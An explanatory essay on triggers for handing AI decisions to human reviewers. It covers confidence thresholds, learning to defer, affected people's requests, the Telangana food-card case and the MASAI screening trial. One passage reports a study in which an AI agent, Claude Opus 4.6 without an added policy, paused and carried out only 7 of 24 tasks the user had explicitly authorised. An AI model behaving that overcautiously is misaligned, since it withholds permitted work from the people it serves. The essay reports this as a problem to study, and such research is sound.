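# Who should trigger an AI system's handoff to human judgment

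## What a handoff is and who can start one

Governments and companies use AI systems to decide, or to help decide, who gets a loan, a welfare payment, a job interview or cover for a medical procedure. Some of those decisions should go to a person instead. A *handoff* is the moment a case or decision passes from an AI system to a human who has authority over it. The event that starts it is the *trigger*, and the human who receives the case is the *reviewer*. The model can trigger a handoff when a score it produces falls below some threshold. The *affected person*, the one the decision is about, can trigger one by asking for a human or by revealing something that changes how the organisation treats the case. The *operator*, the organisation that deploys the system, can set rules in advance for when a handoff happens, and so can a legislature or a court.

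Bismillah Bee's case in the Indian city of Hyderabad shows how each would work. In 2021, Telangana state officials refused to renew her card, which entitles poor families to rice at one rupee a kilogram, wrongly saying that her household owned a car. Samagra Vedika, software that merges records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident, had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case, based on a year of reporting by Al Jazeera.

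The software uses entity resolution, a technique that compares pairs of records and scores how likely they are to describe the same person. A "tolerance threshold" then determines whether the score counts as a match (Amnesty International, 2024). The state could have set a second threshold and sent every score between the two to an official before refusing anyone. "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" look like a pair that belongs in that range, but outsiders can't check because neither the state nor the vendor has released the code.

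Bee could also have started the handoff herself. She could have asked for a human, or brought proof of the mistake, as she later did when a non-profit helped her trace the car's real owner. If the office had kept a special track for families in medical crisis, she could have reported that her husband had mouth cancer. A rule could have started the handoff too, by requiring a home visit before any refusal over a car. On paper, Telangana did still require physical verification, but Bee says nobody came.

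Newer systems raise the same problem. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reports that US Veterans Affairs employees blame an automated claims tool for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Medicare, the federal health insurer for older Americans, now uses AI to evaluate some requests for prior authorisation of treatment. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) link that programme to delays, denials of care and reports of harm to patients. They cite records that their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to get.

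### What counts as a handoff

An AI system can stop without handing anything to anyone. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on compiling written policies into programs that check an AI agent's behaviour, includes a usefully strict test for escalation in customer service. A reply counts as escalation if it transfers the user to a live agent, opens a ticket that a specialist will handle, or tells the user that a human will be in touch. Declining the request, apologising, asking a clarifying question, or giving out a phone number for the user to ring doesn't count. The program separately checks whether escalation was warranted, and the agent fails if it escalates needlessly or doesn't escalate when it should.

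*Abstention* is a broader term than *handoff* and covers any case where a system holds back from deciding or acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back when they should. It gives credit to an agent that asks which patient or flight the user meant, even if no human with authority is told. A system can also fall back on other software. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies ranking systems that, when unsure, may revert to a default such as a list of the most popular items.

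Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, sort an agent's justified pauses by what should follow. If the user left out a required detail, the agent asks for it. If the agent cannot confirm that an earlier step worked, it runs one limited check. If neither step can resolve the problem, the agent hands off and tells the human what it tried, which condition failed and what decision is needed. The distinction matters because agents can pause often and needlessly. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 with no added policy carried out only 7 of 24 tasks that the user had explicitly authorised.

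Silence is another thing that can pass for a handoff. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a shared record format in which approval, override, abstention and escalation are separate events, so that a deliberate "I should not decide this" never looks the same as a timeout. (Their "handoff" includes the passing of work between shifts; their "escalation" comes closer to the sense used here.)

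Human approval of every output is harder to distinguish from a handoff, because both involve a human. Research on *learning to defer*, which trains a system to pass on cases that a human is expected to handle better, assigns each decision to either the model or the human. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) contrasts this with designs in which the human always decides and the system only chooses what information to show. Officially, Telangana used the second kind of design. Officials had to consult Samagra Vedika on every applicant, and could then either follow it or justify departing from it in writing, with reasons and evidence. Agreeing required no justification. Although an official was involved in every case, the software's answer stood unless someone made the effort to overturn it.

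### Before the decision or after it

A handoff can come before or after a decision takes effect, and the timing affects who has to wait. If it comes before, the operator waits while the claim sits in a queue, and any existing benefit can continue. If it comes after, the person affected by the decision waits. By January 2024, Bee had gone more than seven years without her ration, counting from when the state first cancelled her card in 2016, and a court-ordered recheck of cancelled cards had been under way for well over a year. Some actions, such as deleting a record, leave nothing to review. An agent that mentions a concern only after the deletion is reporting a loss, so *AgentAbstain* gives no credit for warnings that arrive after the act.

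Who can object in time depends on who operates the tool. That person, the *user*, is often not the person affected by the decision. For example, a recruiter uses software to screen job applicants, who may not know it exists. Writers on contestability, the ability to challenge an automated decision, call the applicant a "decision-subject", as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) does. This difference is easy to miss in work on chatbots, where the customer who types is usually also the one who suffers from a mistake. In hiring software, a clarifying question goes to the recruiter, and a "talk to a human" button on the recruiter's screen does not help the applicant.

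A worker who watches the system and steps in can also start a handoff, but does not fit neatly into any of the three parties. Such a worker is on the operator's side but acts on judgement rather than a rule fixed beforehand, and can do so only where someone has the time to watch. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separates chats that an algorithm escalated from chats that a supervising worker took over unprompted. The unprompted takeovers resolved issues effectively and partly restored customers' mood, whereas help that came after frustration had built up did much less. The workers chose which chats to enter, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of their takeovers.

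### What each party knows

The model provides a confidence score instantly for every case. In *selective prediction*, the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose model decides clear applications and leaves borderline ones to a human analyst. But a score can reflect only the information the model received, so a complete file about the wrong Syed Ali might not produce a low score. Doku separates uncertainty due to missing data, such as a new customer with no history, from uncertainty due to missing context, such as tastes that have changed since the data was collected. Confidence scores based on the amount of data worked well for the first kind, but on one test of film ratings split by date, they did no better than abstaining at random.

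The affected person has the facts that the file lacks. Bee knew there was no car, but she could not know how the match had come about or what it would take to change it.

The operator knows the stakes, the law and the staffing. A confidence score reflects none of these, and it can be the same for a decision about a parking permit as for one about a food card. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that policy should settle which actions need approval, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and a clever prompt can make it treat a risky step as routine. Whether a handoff is worthwhile also changes from hour to hour with staffing. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when reviewers are few, the downside of sending them one more case depends on how long the queue already is.

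However, the operator has its own interests as well as knowledge. Amnesty International observes that a state which buys fraud-detection software has to justify the expense by finding fraud, and this pushes it towards thresholds that flag more legitimate claimants. The operator usually sets the threshold for the model's trigger too. Rabanser shows that an operator could also deliberately lower a model's confidence for a chosen group to deny that group service, while overall accuracy stays high. So in practice, the operator determines how independent the model's trigger is.

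### Three forms of the person's trigger

"Letting people ask for a human" covers three different acts, and each demands something different of the person.

A *bare request* needs no reason. The person has only to know that a human is available and that asking is allowed.

A *challenge with reasons* needs an argument. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish it from recourse, which accepts a decision as correct and tells people what to change about themselves, such as paying off a debt before applying again. A challenge starts from the suspicion that the decision is wrong. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards. The first is false data, as with Bee's car. The second is an overruling fact that the system never considered, such as Bee's age and later her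 widowhood, which counted towards eligibility under other criteria. The third is that equally well-supported models give different results for the same individual, which hardly anyone could discover without the operator's help. Challengers may need help with the other two as well, and Bee had a non-profit's support.

A *disclosure-based exception* gives different treatment only to people who reveal a condition or circumstance. An employer might offer applicants who stammer a human interviewer instead of an automated video interview, but only if they mention the stammer. They do not have to show that the system made a mistake. Applicants who disclose give up some privacy and may lose the employer's good opinion.

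Evidence about one form of handoff may not apply to another. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck some 1.9 million deleted cards, and people filed 491,899 applications for verification, roughly one for every four cards. That ratio gives some indication of how many people will file papers after losing a benefit. It is a poor guide to how many would press a button while a decision was pending, and a worse one to how many would tell a welfare office about an illness.

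### Four measures

Comparing triggers requires a common measure. Suppose an AI system makes 100 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and a trigger hands off 20 of the 100, including 6 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of cases the model decides itself | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Selective risk | Error rate on the cases the model decides itself | 4 of 80, or 5% |
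| Catch rate | Share of the wrong decisions that reach a reviewer | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Review load | Number of cases reviewers must handle | 20 |

Coverage and selective risk come from selective prediction. If c(X) is the confidence score for case X, t is the threshold, and acc(X) is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, then coverage is the probability that a score meets the threshold, P(c(X) ≥ t), and selective risk is the error rate among the cases that meet it, 1 − E[acc(X) | c(X) ≥ t]. Both measures also apply to the other triggers if we replace the condition c(X) ≥ t with "nobody handed the case off".

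No single measure is enough. An operator can reach a catch rate of 100% by handing off every case, so the fair comparison is with a random selection of the same number of cases. In the example, 20 cases drawn at random would contain about 2 of the 10 wrong decisions, while the trigger catches 6, or three times as many. Reviewers may also fail to correct the errors they receive. If they correct only half of those 6 and introduce no new errors, 7 of the 100 decisions still end up wrong.

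How well cases are sorted for human review can matter more than how accurate the model is. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. For agent and reviewers together to reach a 76% target, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. These review rates assume a fixed success rate for the human reviewers, which the study did not measure.

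Catch rate is the hardest of the four to measure in real use, because it depends on errors that nobody reviewed. By July 2022 Telangana had processed 205,734 of the recheck applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. That is the share of reviewed cases that reviewers reversed, like the 6 in 20 in the example. The Pulitzer Center takes it to mean that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, but the figure doesn't show how many cards the state wrongly cancelled among families who never applied. To find that out, an operator has to have reviewers check a random sample of the decisions that no trigger picked out.

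## The case for letting the model decide

Because a model scores every case before the decision takes effect, the person affected doesn't have to know that the software exists, suspect a mistake or find the right form. The scoring also doesn't get worse with fatigue, as a human reviewer's judgment may. Supporters of this trigger make the stronger claim that a good enough score can pick out the cases the model would get wrong. If a model makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions and gives those 10 its lowest scores, the operator can hand off those 10 cases and leave no errors among the other 90. The trigger in the earlier example handed off 20 cases and still missed 4 errors.

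Online platforms already work roughly like this. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation at Facebook, where an algorithm filters out posts that plainly break the rules and human moderators screen the rest. The theory behind such systems is more than sixty years old, and much of it concerns when a handoff is worthwhile.

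### Chow's rule

The theory began with machines that read printed characters and could reject illegible ones. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when rejecting a character is better than guessing.

Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1 and a handoff costs c, whatever the case. (This c is a price, and has nothing to do with the confidence score c(X) above.) Let p(x) be the probability of the most likely answer for case x, and assume for now that the model gets these probabilities right. If the model decides, it should give the most likely answer, which is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). The expected cost is therefore

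(1 − p(x)) × 1 + p(x) × 0 = 1 − p(x).

Handing off costs c, so a handoff is cheaper whenever

1 − p(x) > c.

Taking the cheaper option in each case gives the lowest total cost of any rule that uses the same information. With c = 0.01, the operator would pay for up to 100 reviews to prevent one error, and the model decides only when it is at least 99% sure. With c = 0.2, it needs to be only 80% sure. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so the model never hands off if c is 0.5 or more.

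Chow's rule in this form treats all mistakes as equally bad, but few operators should. Take a system that decides which families get food cards, and let p be the probability that a family is eligible. Suppose that refusing an eligible family carries a loss of 1, granting a card to an ineligible one a loss of 0.1, and a handoff a loss of 0.01. Refusing then has an expected loss of p, and granting has an expected loss of 0.1 × (1 − p). The system should refuse only if p is below 1%, grant if p is above 90%, and hand off everything in between. So a person would decide for families with a 2% or an 85% chance of being eligible. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) use the same three-way split in one of their systems, and they choose the two thresholds by trying 1,000 random combinations and keeping the best.

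### Choosing a threshold

An operator rarely knows c. It is more likely to know how many reviewers it employs or what error rate it can accept, and selective prediction starts from those numbers. It treats the system as a pair of functions (f, g), where the predictor f gives an answer for each case and the selector g gives 1 if the system should act on that answer and 0 if it should hold back. The simplest selector applies a threshold t to the confidence p(x), so that g(x) = 1 if p(x) ≥ t and 0 otherwise.

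Raising the threshold t lowers coverage. The operator hopes it also lowers selective risk, but that depends on the scores. Doku proves that accuracy on the remaining cases never falls as t rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones", meaning bands of scores in which the model is right more often than it is above the band. Accuracy above a low threshold is a weighted average of accuracy inside the band and accuracy above it, so cutting off a more accurate band lowers the average. The operator then pays reviewers to take cases the model handles better than the ones it keeps.

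The order of the scores matters more here than their exact values. If a model's confidence is always ten points too high, the operator can raise the threshold by ten points and lose nothing. But if the model gives 90% both to cases it nearly always gets right and to cases it often gets wrong, no threshold can separate them. Rabanser shows that the usual ways of correcting overconfidence after training can't close the whole gap between a real selector and a perfect one, because they change the scores but leave the cases in the same order. At any given coverage, the same cases still go to reviewers. Chow's rule does need accurate probabilities, because it compares them with a price.

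Rabanser traces the rest of the gap to causes such as noise in the data, a model too simple for the task and too few test cases. Some are easier to fix than others. A larger test set reduces the statistical error, but noise in the outcomes limits how well any model can do.

A threshold that worked on past cases may have worked by luck. To guard against this, an operator can set aside cases with known answers and use them to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that works with any uncertainty score, however crude:

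1. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds, a maximum error rate α, and a probability δ of missing it that the operator will tolerate.
2. For each threshold, count the set-aside cases that pass, n, and the share of them that the model got wrong.
3. Add a safety margin to that share. One version of the margin is √(ln(K/δ) / 2n).
4. Of the thresholds whose total is no higher than α, choose the one that lets the model answer most often. If there are none, report that the target is out of reach.

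With probability at least 1 − δ, any threshold this procedure returns has a true error rate of at most α. This holds because each of the K candidates has at most a δ/K chance of a misleading result, so the chance that any of them produces one is at most δ.

The margin can be large. Suppose 1,000 set-aside cases pass a threshold and the model gets 30 of them wrong, an error rate of 3%. With 10 candidates and δ = 5%, the margin is about 5.1 points, so the operator can promise only an error rate of at most 8.1%. With 100 cases and 3 errors, that limit rises to about 19%. Dong and Shinnou also use an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, which lowers the limit in the 1,000-case example to below 5%.

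They tested the method on seven small open language models, splitting the questions at random 100 times. A model called Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of a set of common-sense questions wrong when it answered all of them. Held to a 5% error rate, it answered 66% of the questions, and at 10% it answered 87%. Vicuna-13B, which got 34.7% wrong, usually couldn't meet the 5% target at any threshold, and at 10% it answered only 13%. A selector can't rescue a weak model without sending most of the work to people. (In these experiments Dong and Shinnou scanned the observed scores without dividing δ among them, which is looser than the procedure their main theorem covers.)

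The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the set-aside ones. An operator who calibrates on last year's claims has no guarantee for claims filed under a new law. The guarantee also applies to the average across everyone whose case the model decides, so it can hold while one group fares much worse. It limits selective risk but doesn't limit the number of needless handoffs.

### Comparing the model with the reviewer

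Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every handoff. But the human who takes over can also be wrong, more often on some cases than on others. Madras and colleagues describe a model that screens for melanoma and performs badly on a type without pigment. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send those cases to a doctor, which adds errors and delay if the doctor is even worse at spotting that type.

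Learning to defer therefore compares two chances of error. If h(x) is the probability that the human decides case x correctly, the system should hand off when

1 − p(x) > (1 − h(x)) + c.

The left side is the expected cost of letting the model decide. The right side is the expected cost of human error plus the price of the handoff. Here are two cases with c = 0.01:

| Case | Cost if the model decides | Cost of a handoff | Cheaper option |
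|---|---|---|---|
| Model 70% right, human 60% right | 0.30 | 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41 | Keep |
| Model 95% right, human 99% right | 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | Hand off |

A confidence threshold of 90% would assign both cases wrongly. It would send the 70% case to a person who is more likely than the model to make a mistake, and leave the 95% case with the model when a person would be less likely to make one.

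Madras and colleagues prove that Chow's rule is a special case of learning to defer. If the reviewer has the same error rate on every case, say 20%, that rate can be added to the fixed penalty for handing off a case. Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.21 then makes the same choices as learning to defer with c = 0.01. The two rules differ only when the reviewer is better at some cases than others, as any specialist is.

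Systems built on language models often skip the comparison. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that sends each question to a small model, then to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low, and to a human expert if the uncertainty is too high. It applies a fixed penalty to each handoff and treats the expert's answer as the truth, which repeats Chow's assumption. The system also adjusts its thresholds as it runs, using the experts' answers. It gets those answers only for the cases it handed off, so it can't use its confident mistakes to correct the thresholds.

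### Training the predictor and the deferral rule together

To apply the rule, a system needs an estimate of h(x), which requires records of both what humans decided on past cases and the right answers. The obvious approach is to train one model to predict the outcome, train a second to predict whether the human will be right, and then hand off whenever the second gives the higher probability. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this produces the best possible rule.

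Real models have limits, and Mozannar and Sontag use a simple example to show what goes wrong. Suppose the cases fall into two groups and the human is perfect on the larger one. The model can only separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line. Trained alone, it learns the line that makes the fewest errors across both groups, which fits neither. It would be better to fit the line to the smaller group alone, since the human can handle the larger one. The staged method can't do this because it trains the predictor before taking the human into account.

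Madras and colleagues train the predictor and the handoff decision together with one objective. For each past case, the model produces a prediction and a probability of passing the case to a human. The training penalty is the model's error if it keeps the case and the human's error if it passes, weighted by the probability of each, with an optional extra penalty for passing. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the errors of the whole system, so it gives little weight to the predictor's errors on cases that will go to the human.

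They tested this on two datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of hospital patients. Because records of real decisions were hard to get, they simulated the humans with other models that had extra information. In one test they flipped 30% of the simulated human's answers about younger defendants, or about male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best combined systems still beat both the model and the simulated human working alone, by passing on more cases from the group where the simulated human was reliable. A system that went by the model's uncertainty could not distinguish between the groups in this way.

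Mozannar and Sontag found a neater way to train the two parts, by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. A model that sorts cases into K classes gets K + 1 outputs. On every training case, the method rewards the model for giving a high score to the correct class. If the human also got that case right, it rewards a high score for "defer" as well. In symbols, if q(y) is the model's share of probability on the correct class y, and q(defer) its share on deferring, the penalty for one case is

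−log q(y) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer).

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best scores under this penalty are the probability of each class and the probability that the human is right, all divided by the same number. The largest score therefore identifies the best choice. In the case where the model is 70% right and the human 60%, the scores are 0.70/1.60 = 0.44 for the top class and 0.60/1.60 = 0.38 for "defer", so the model keeps the case. (This version leaves out c, which the designer can add.)

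Joint training helps more when data is scarce. One experiment used small photographs in ten classes and a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and the staged method 62.3%. With the full training set, joint training's average advantage across different experts was about one percentage point. In a test on classifying 24,783 tweets for hate speech, joint training scored 92.9% and the staged method 92.4% with one of the simulated experts. Mozannar and Sontag conclude that both were close to the best possible.

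Another of their experiments drew the expert's answers from labels that real people had given to the same kind of photograph. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. The staged system scored 95.1%, so it saved labour but didn't improve accuracy. The joint system scored 96.3%, but it handed off 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the staged system. By Chow's accounting, the extra 1.2 points of accuracy justify the extra handoffs only if a handoff is less than about 4% as bad as an error.

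The joint method has a weakness in the kind of example that motivated it. In a simulation of the two groups, it did no better than the staged method when trained with the standard penalty. It beat the staged method, by 6.4 points on average, only after Mozannar and Sontag changed the penalty so that the model ignored the correct class wherever the expert was right. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains that training with these early penalties can fail to find a perfect predictor and deferral rule even when the available models include them. Later researchers have developed penalties that fix this, and have extended the method to systems that choose among several experts.

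In a comparison on patient records, *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* found that handing off patients by a model's uncertainty alone brought only a minor benefit. The model predicted whether patients had other serious illnesses, and scored 0.70 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Learning to defer handed off 54% of patients and raised the score to 0.82 on the rest. A version that also took account of the model's uncertainty needed to hand off only 49%. These scores leave out the patients who went to a doctor, so they don't show how well the whole system did.

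### Evidence from medicine

Most of these experiments use software or samples from old records in place of a human. Medical imaging comes closer to real use, because hospitals have many similar cases, trained readers and, eventually, a diagnosis to check against.

The 2023 system CoDoC was an early attempt to put deferral into medical practice. It uses the confidence score of an existing diagnostic AI to choose between the AI's reading and a clinician's. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies the same idea to liver scarring. In that study, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at the early stages. A system that used both reduced the number of scans needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%. Learning to defer relies on such differences between human and model, which a threshold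 on the model's confidence would not have revealed.

*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* compared three readers' performance with and without software that chose which eye photographs an ophthalmologist needed to see, using more than 6,000 images per reader. The software cut the share needing direct review to 28–30%. Accuracy rose for two of the readers, in one case from 93.0% to 95.8%. But sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes caught, fell by about one percentage point for all three. For a screening programme, that small loss may matter more than the gain in accuracy, because accuracy counts a needless referral and a missed disease equally.

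The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme, where two radiologists read every mammogram as standard practice. The trial compared this with AI-supported reading, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains.

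*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In later results, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than the discovery of harmless tumours.

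The final results concern interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds in women whose last mammogram was judged clear. These cancers reveal errors that no trigger picked out. According to the position paper, their rate was 12% lower with AI support. That difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher, which was statistically significant, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

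MASAI is strong evidence for letting software direct experts' attention, but weaker evidence for the model's trigger as this section has described it. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. The trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of assigning readers by score.

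The score also measured the risk of cancer rather than the software's uncertainty. Under Chow's basic rule, an image that almost certainly shows cancer would need no second opinion, because the software is sure of its answer, but in MASAI such an image went to two readers. That can make sense when, as in the food card example, one kind of error is worse than the other. If a missed cancer is far worse than a needless recall, a second reader is most valuable where cancer is most likely, even if the software has little doubt.

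A high-risk group doesn't contain all the mistakes either. *Performance across different versions* looked back at Norwegian mammograms using the software version from MASAI and a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which were diagnosed after screening had missed them. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader under the MASAI rule. Some may not have been visible at the time of screening, in which case no score could have flagged them.

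### When the human knows something the model does not

Even when a model makes perfect use of the information in a file, a human can make a better judgment by knowing something the file leaves out. A doctor, for example, may have treated the patient for years or noticed something during a conversation. Such knowledge is the best reason to hand a decision to a human, but it also makes it hard to know when to do so.

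Suppose the software can't distinguish between a group of patients from their files, and the model is right for 80% of them. For half of these patients, the doctor knows something decisive from their history and is right 99% of the time. For the other half, she knows nothing extra and is right 55% of the time. Her average is 77%, so a deferral rule that uses only the files leaves them all to the model, and the system is right 80% of the time. Handing off only the patients she knows more about would raise that to 89.5%, before accounting for the burden of the handoffs, but the software can't identify those patients.

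Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove in general that the part of the system that chooses who decides must be able to locate every region where the human is better. This gets harder as the human's expertise gets finer, and it becomes impossible in general when that expertise depends on information the system can't observe. They also note that a system that could predict exactly where the human is right would have absorbed so much of the human's knowledge that it might no longer need the human.

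Even a perfect choice of who decides can waste information. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, imagine a task with four equally likely answers, where the right one depends on two yes-or-no facts. The model knows one fact, perhaps from a patient's vital signs, and the human knows the other, perhaps from talking to the patient. Each fact rules out two answers, so the model and the human each have to guess between the remaining two. The system is therefore right half the time whichever of them it chooses, although someone who knew both facts would be right every time.

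The proposed remedy, Learning to Ask, uses an ordinary model and an "enriched" model that takes the human's input as well as the case file. A selector estimates how much that input would reduce the expected error on each case. If the operator can consult the expert on only 20% of cases, the system picks those with the largest expected reduction. The expert can supply an opinion, a test result, a level of doubt or other information, whereas learning to defer uses only the expert's final answer.

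The benefit of Learning to Ask depended on what the expert supplied. Pugnana and colleagues tested it on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each of which at least three physicians had checked for four conditions. When the simulated expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not, Learning to Ask did no better than learning to defer. When the system received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy rose by up to about 5%, with the largest gain when it consulted the experts on 90% of the images. The system beat both the experts and the model alone only when it consulted the experts on at least 95%. The comparison also favoured Learning to Ask, because it received the pooled views of several physicians while learning to defer received only one simulated verdict.

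Learning to Ask also shifts the decision to the enriched model, with the human supplying evidence, so there is no handoff in the sense used here. An operator who wants a person to have the final say can instead send the reviewer the model's evidence along with the case. In the example with four answers, that would also give perfect accuracy if the reviewer used both facts.

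## The case for letting the affected person decide

Software can't tell which patients a doctor knows something extra about, but a patient can come forward when her own file is wrong. The practical argument for letting the affected person start a handoff depends on what she knows. Arguments from dignity, consent and legitimacy apply even if she has nothing new to tell.

### A fact outside the record

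Let x be everything in a person's record, and let y be 1 if she is eligible for a benefit and 0 if she isn't. The best score a model can compute from the record is

m(x) = P(y = 1 | x),

which is the share of people with that record who are eligible. A model that always gives this score is perfectly calibrated. But if she knows a further fact z, the probability that matters to her is P(y = 1 | x, z), and it can be very different.

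Take 1,000 families whose identical records show a car, which normally rules out a food card. Only 30 of them are eligible, so the model gives every family a 3% chance, and it is right about the group. In 25 of the 1,000 cases, however, the car belongs to somebody else, and 24 of those 25 families are eligible. They know they own no car. Given that fact, their chance of being eligible is 96%, while the model remains 97% sure that they aren't. The two figures are consistent, because the model's score averages over families with and without z:

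0.03 = (25/1,000 × 24/25) + (975/1,000 × 6/975).

Better calibration can't help the 25 families, because the scores already match the outcomes. More training data of the same kind can't help either, because any function of x gives the same output for the same x. No threshold can separate these families from the rest, so the operator has to hand off all 1,000 files or none.

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, call this problem partial observability. Their example is a computer science department that admits graduate students purely on their undergraduate subject and grades, and so misses good applicants who learned the work on the job. The department could ask everyone about work experience, but it can't ask about everything. Extra detail can also add uncertainty, because if a model judges a patient by similar past patients, each new detail leaves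 fewer of them to compare her with.

A request for a human gives the operator information that the record lacks, as long as people with good cases ask more often than people with bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone who asks is eligible are

(odds from the record) × P(asks | eligible) / P(asks | ineligible).

If 10 of the 30 eligible families ask for human review, and 30 of the other 970 do, then 10 of the 40 requests involve wrong refusals, compared with about one in 40 files drawn at random. Requests therefore help the operator find wrong refusals even if nobody gives a reason, but they don't help if every refused family asks. A long form might put off people with weak cases, but it also puts off people with good cases and little time.

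The person also has to know what the record got wrong. Kerry Thornhill gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on new rules in Colorado. An employer rejects an applicant because her file shows four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve. If the employer tells her only that it considered "employment information", she won't know what to check.

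### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan build a legal proposal on the difficulty of spotting exceptions. If a decision-maker could identify the people its rule gets wrong, they argue, it would correct the rule for them. Since it can't, it shouldn't presume that an accurate rule suits the person in front of it. Before doing her serious harm, it should take due care to rule out that she is an exception, and the greater the possible harm, the more care it should take. That involves three steps:

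1. Assess how much harm each possible decision could do to the person.
2. Justify the rule by how much relevant information it uses about her, which Cen and Raghavan call individualisation.
3. Show that the remaining uncertainty is low enough to justify the harm. If a human makes the final decision, the system must communicate that uncertainty in a way the human can use.

The third step is there because some uncertainty remains however much information a rule uses. Today's temperature improves a forecast for tomorrow, but nobody can know exactly how the wind will change overnight. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that decides at birth whether to confine a child for life as a future murderer. Even if the rule used every fact available at birth, its predictions would be far too uncertain to justify the harm.

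A decision can violate this right without being wrong. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court, so the defendant can't prove a mistake. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, some sentences would be right by luck, but the method would still be unfit for the purpose. A careful decision can also turn out badly without violating the right, so disliking the outcome isn't enough to overturn the decision.

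A person who thinks the operator skipped a step could contest the decision afterwards. Cen and Raghavan borrow the procedure from US cases about employment practices that disadvantage a protected group. The challenger first shows that the operator did not meet one of the three requirements. The operator can answer that a different decision would have demanded significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The challenger can rebut this by proposing a better procedure that avoids those problems.

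This would shift less of the burden than Cen and Raghavan want. They criticise a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court against Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had consulted a risk score produced by a secret method. The court reasoned that Loomis could have "denied or explained" the information behind the score. They object that this left him with an enormous burden of proof. Yet in their procedure the challenger still has to act first, and would need the operator's records to do so. Making the operator justify its rule in advance helps the challenger only if she can see the justification.

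The right to be an exception also differs from a right to a handoff in that it protects people who never ask, since the operator has to check before it acts. But an algorithm that met all three requirements could decide alone.

### Dignity, consent and legitimacy

US courts already treat some decisions as too grave for a rule to settle. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the character and record of the individual offender. Cen and Raghavan connect this to a version of dignity in which society owes each person recognition as an individual. A decision based on a prediction can fail to give that recognition. If a college rejects an applicant because similar students did badly, it holds her responsible for their results. Adding more detail makes those students more like her, but the prediction still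 rests on other people's results.

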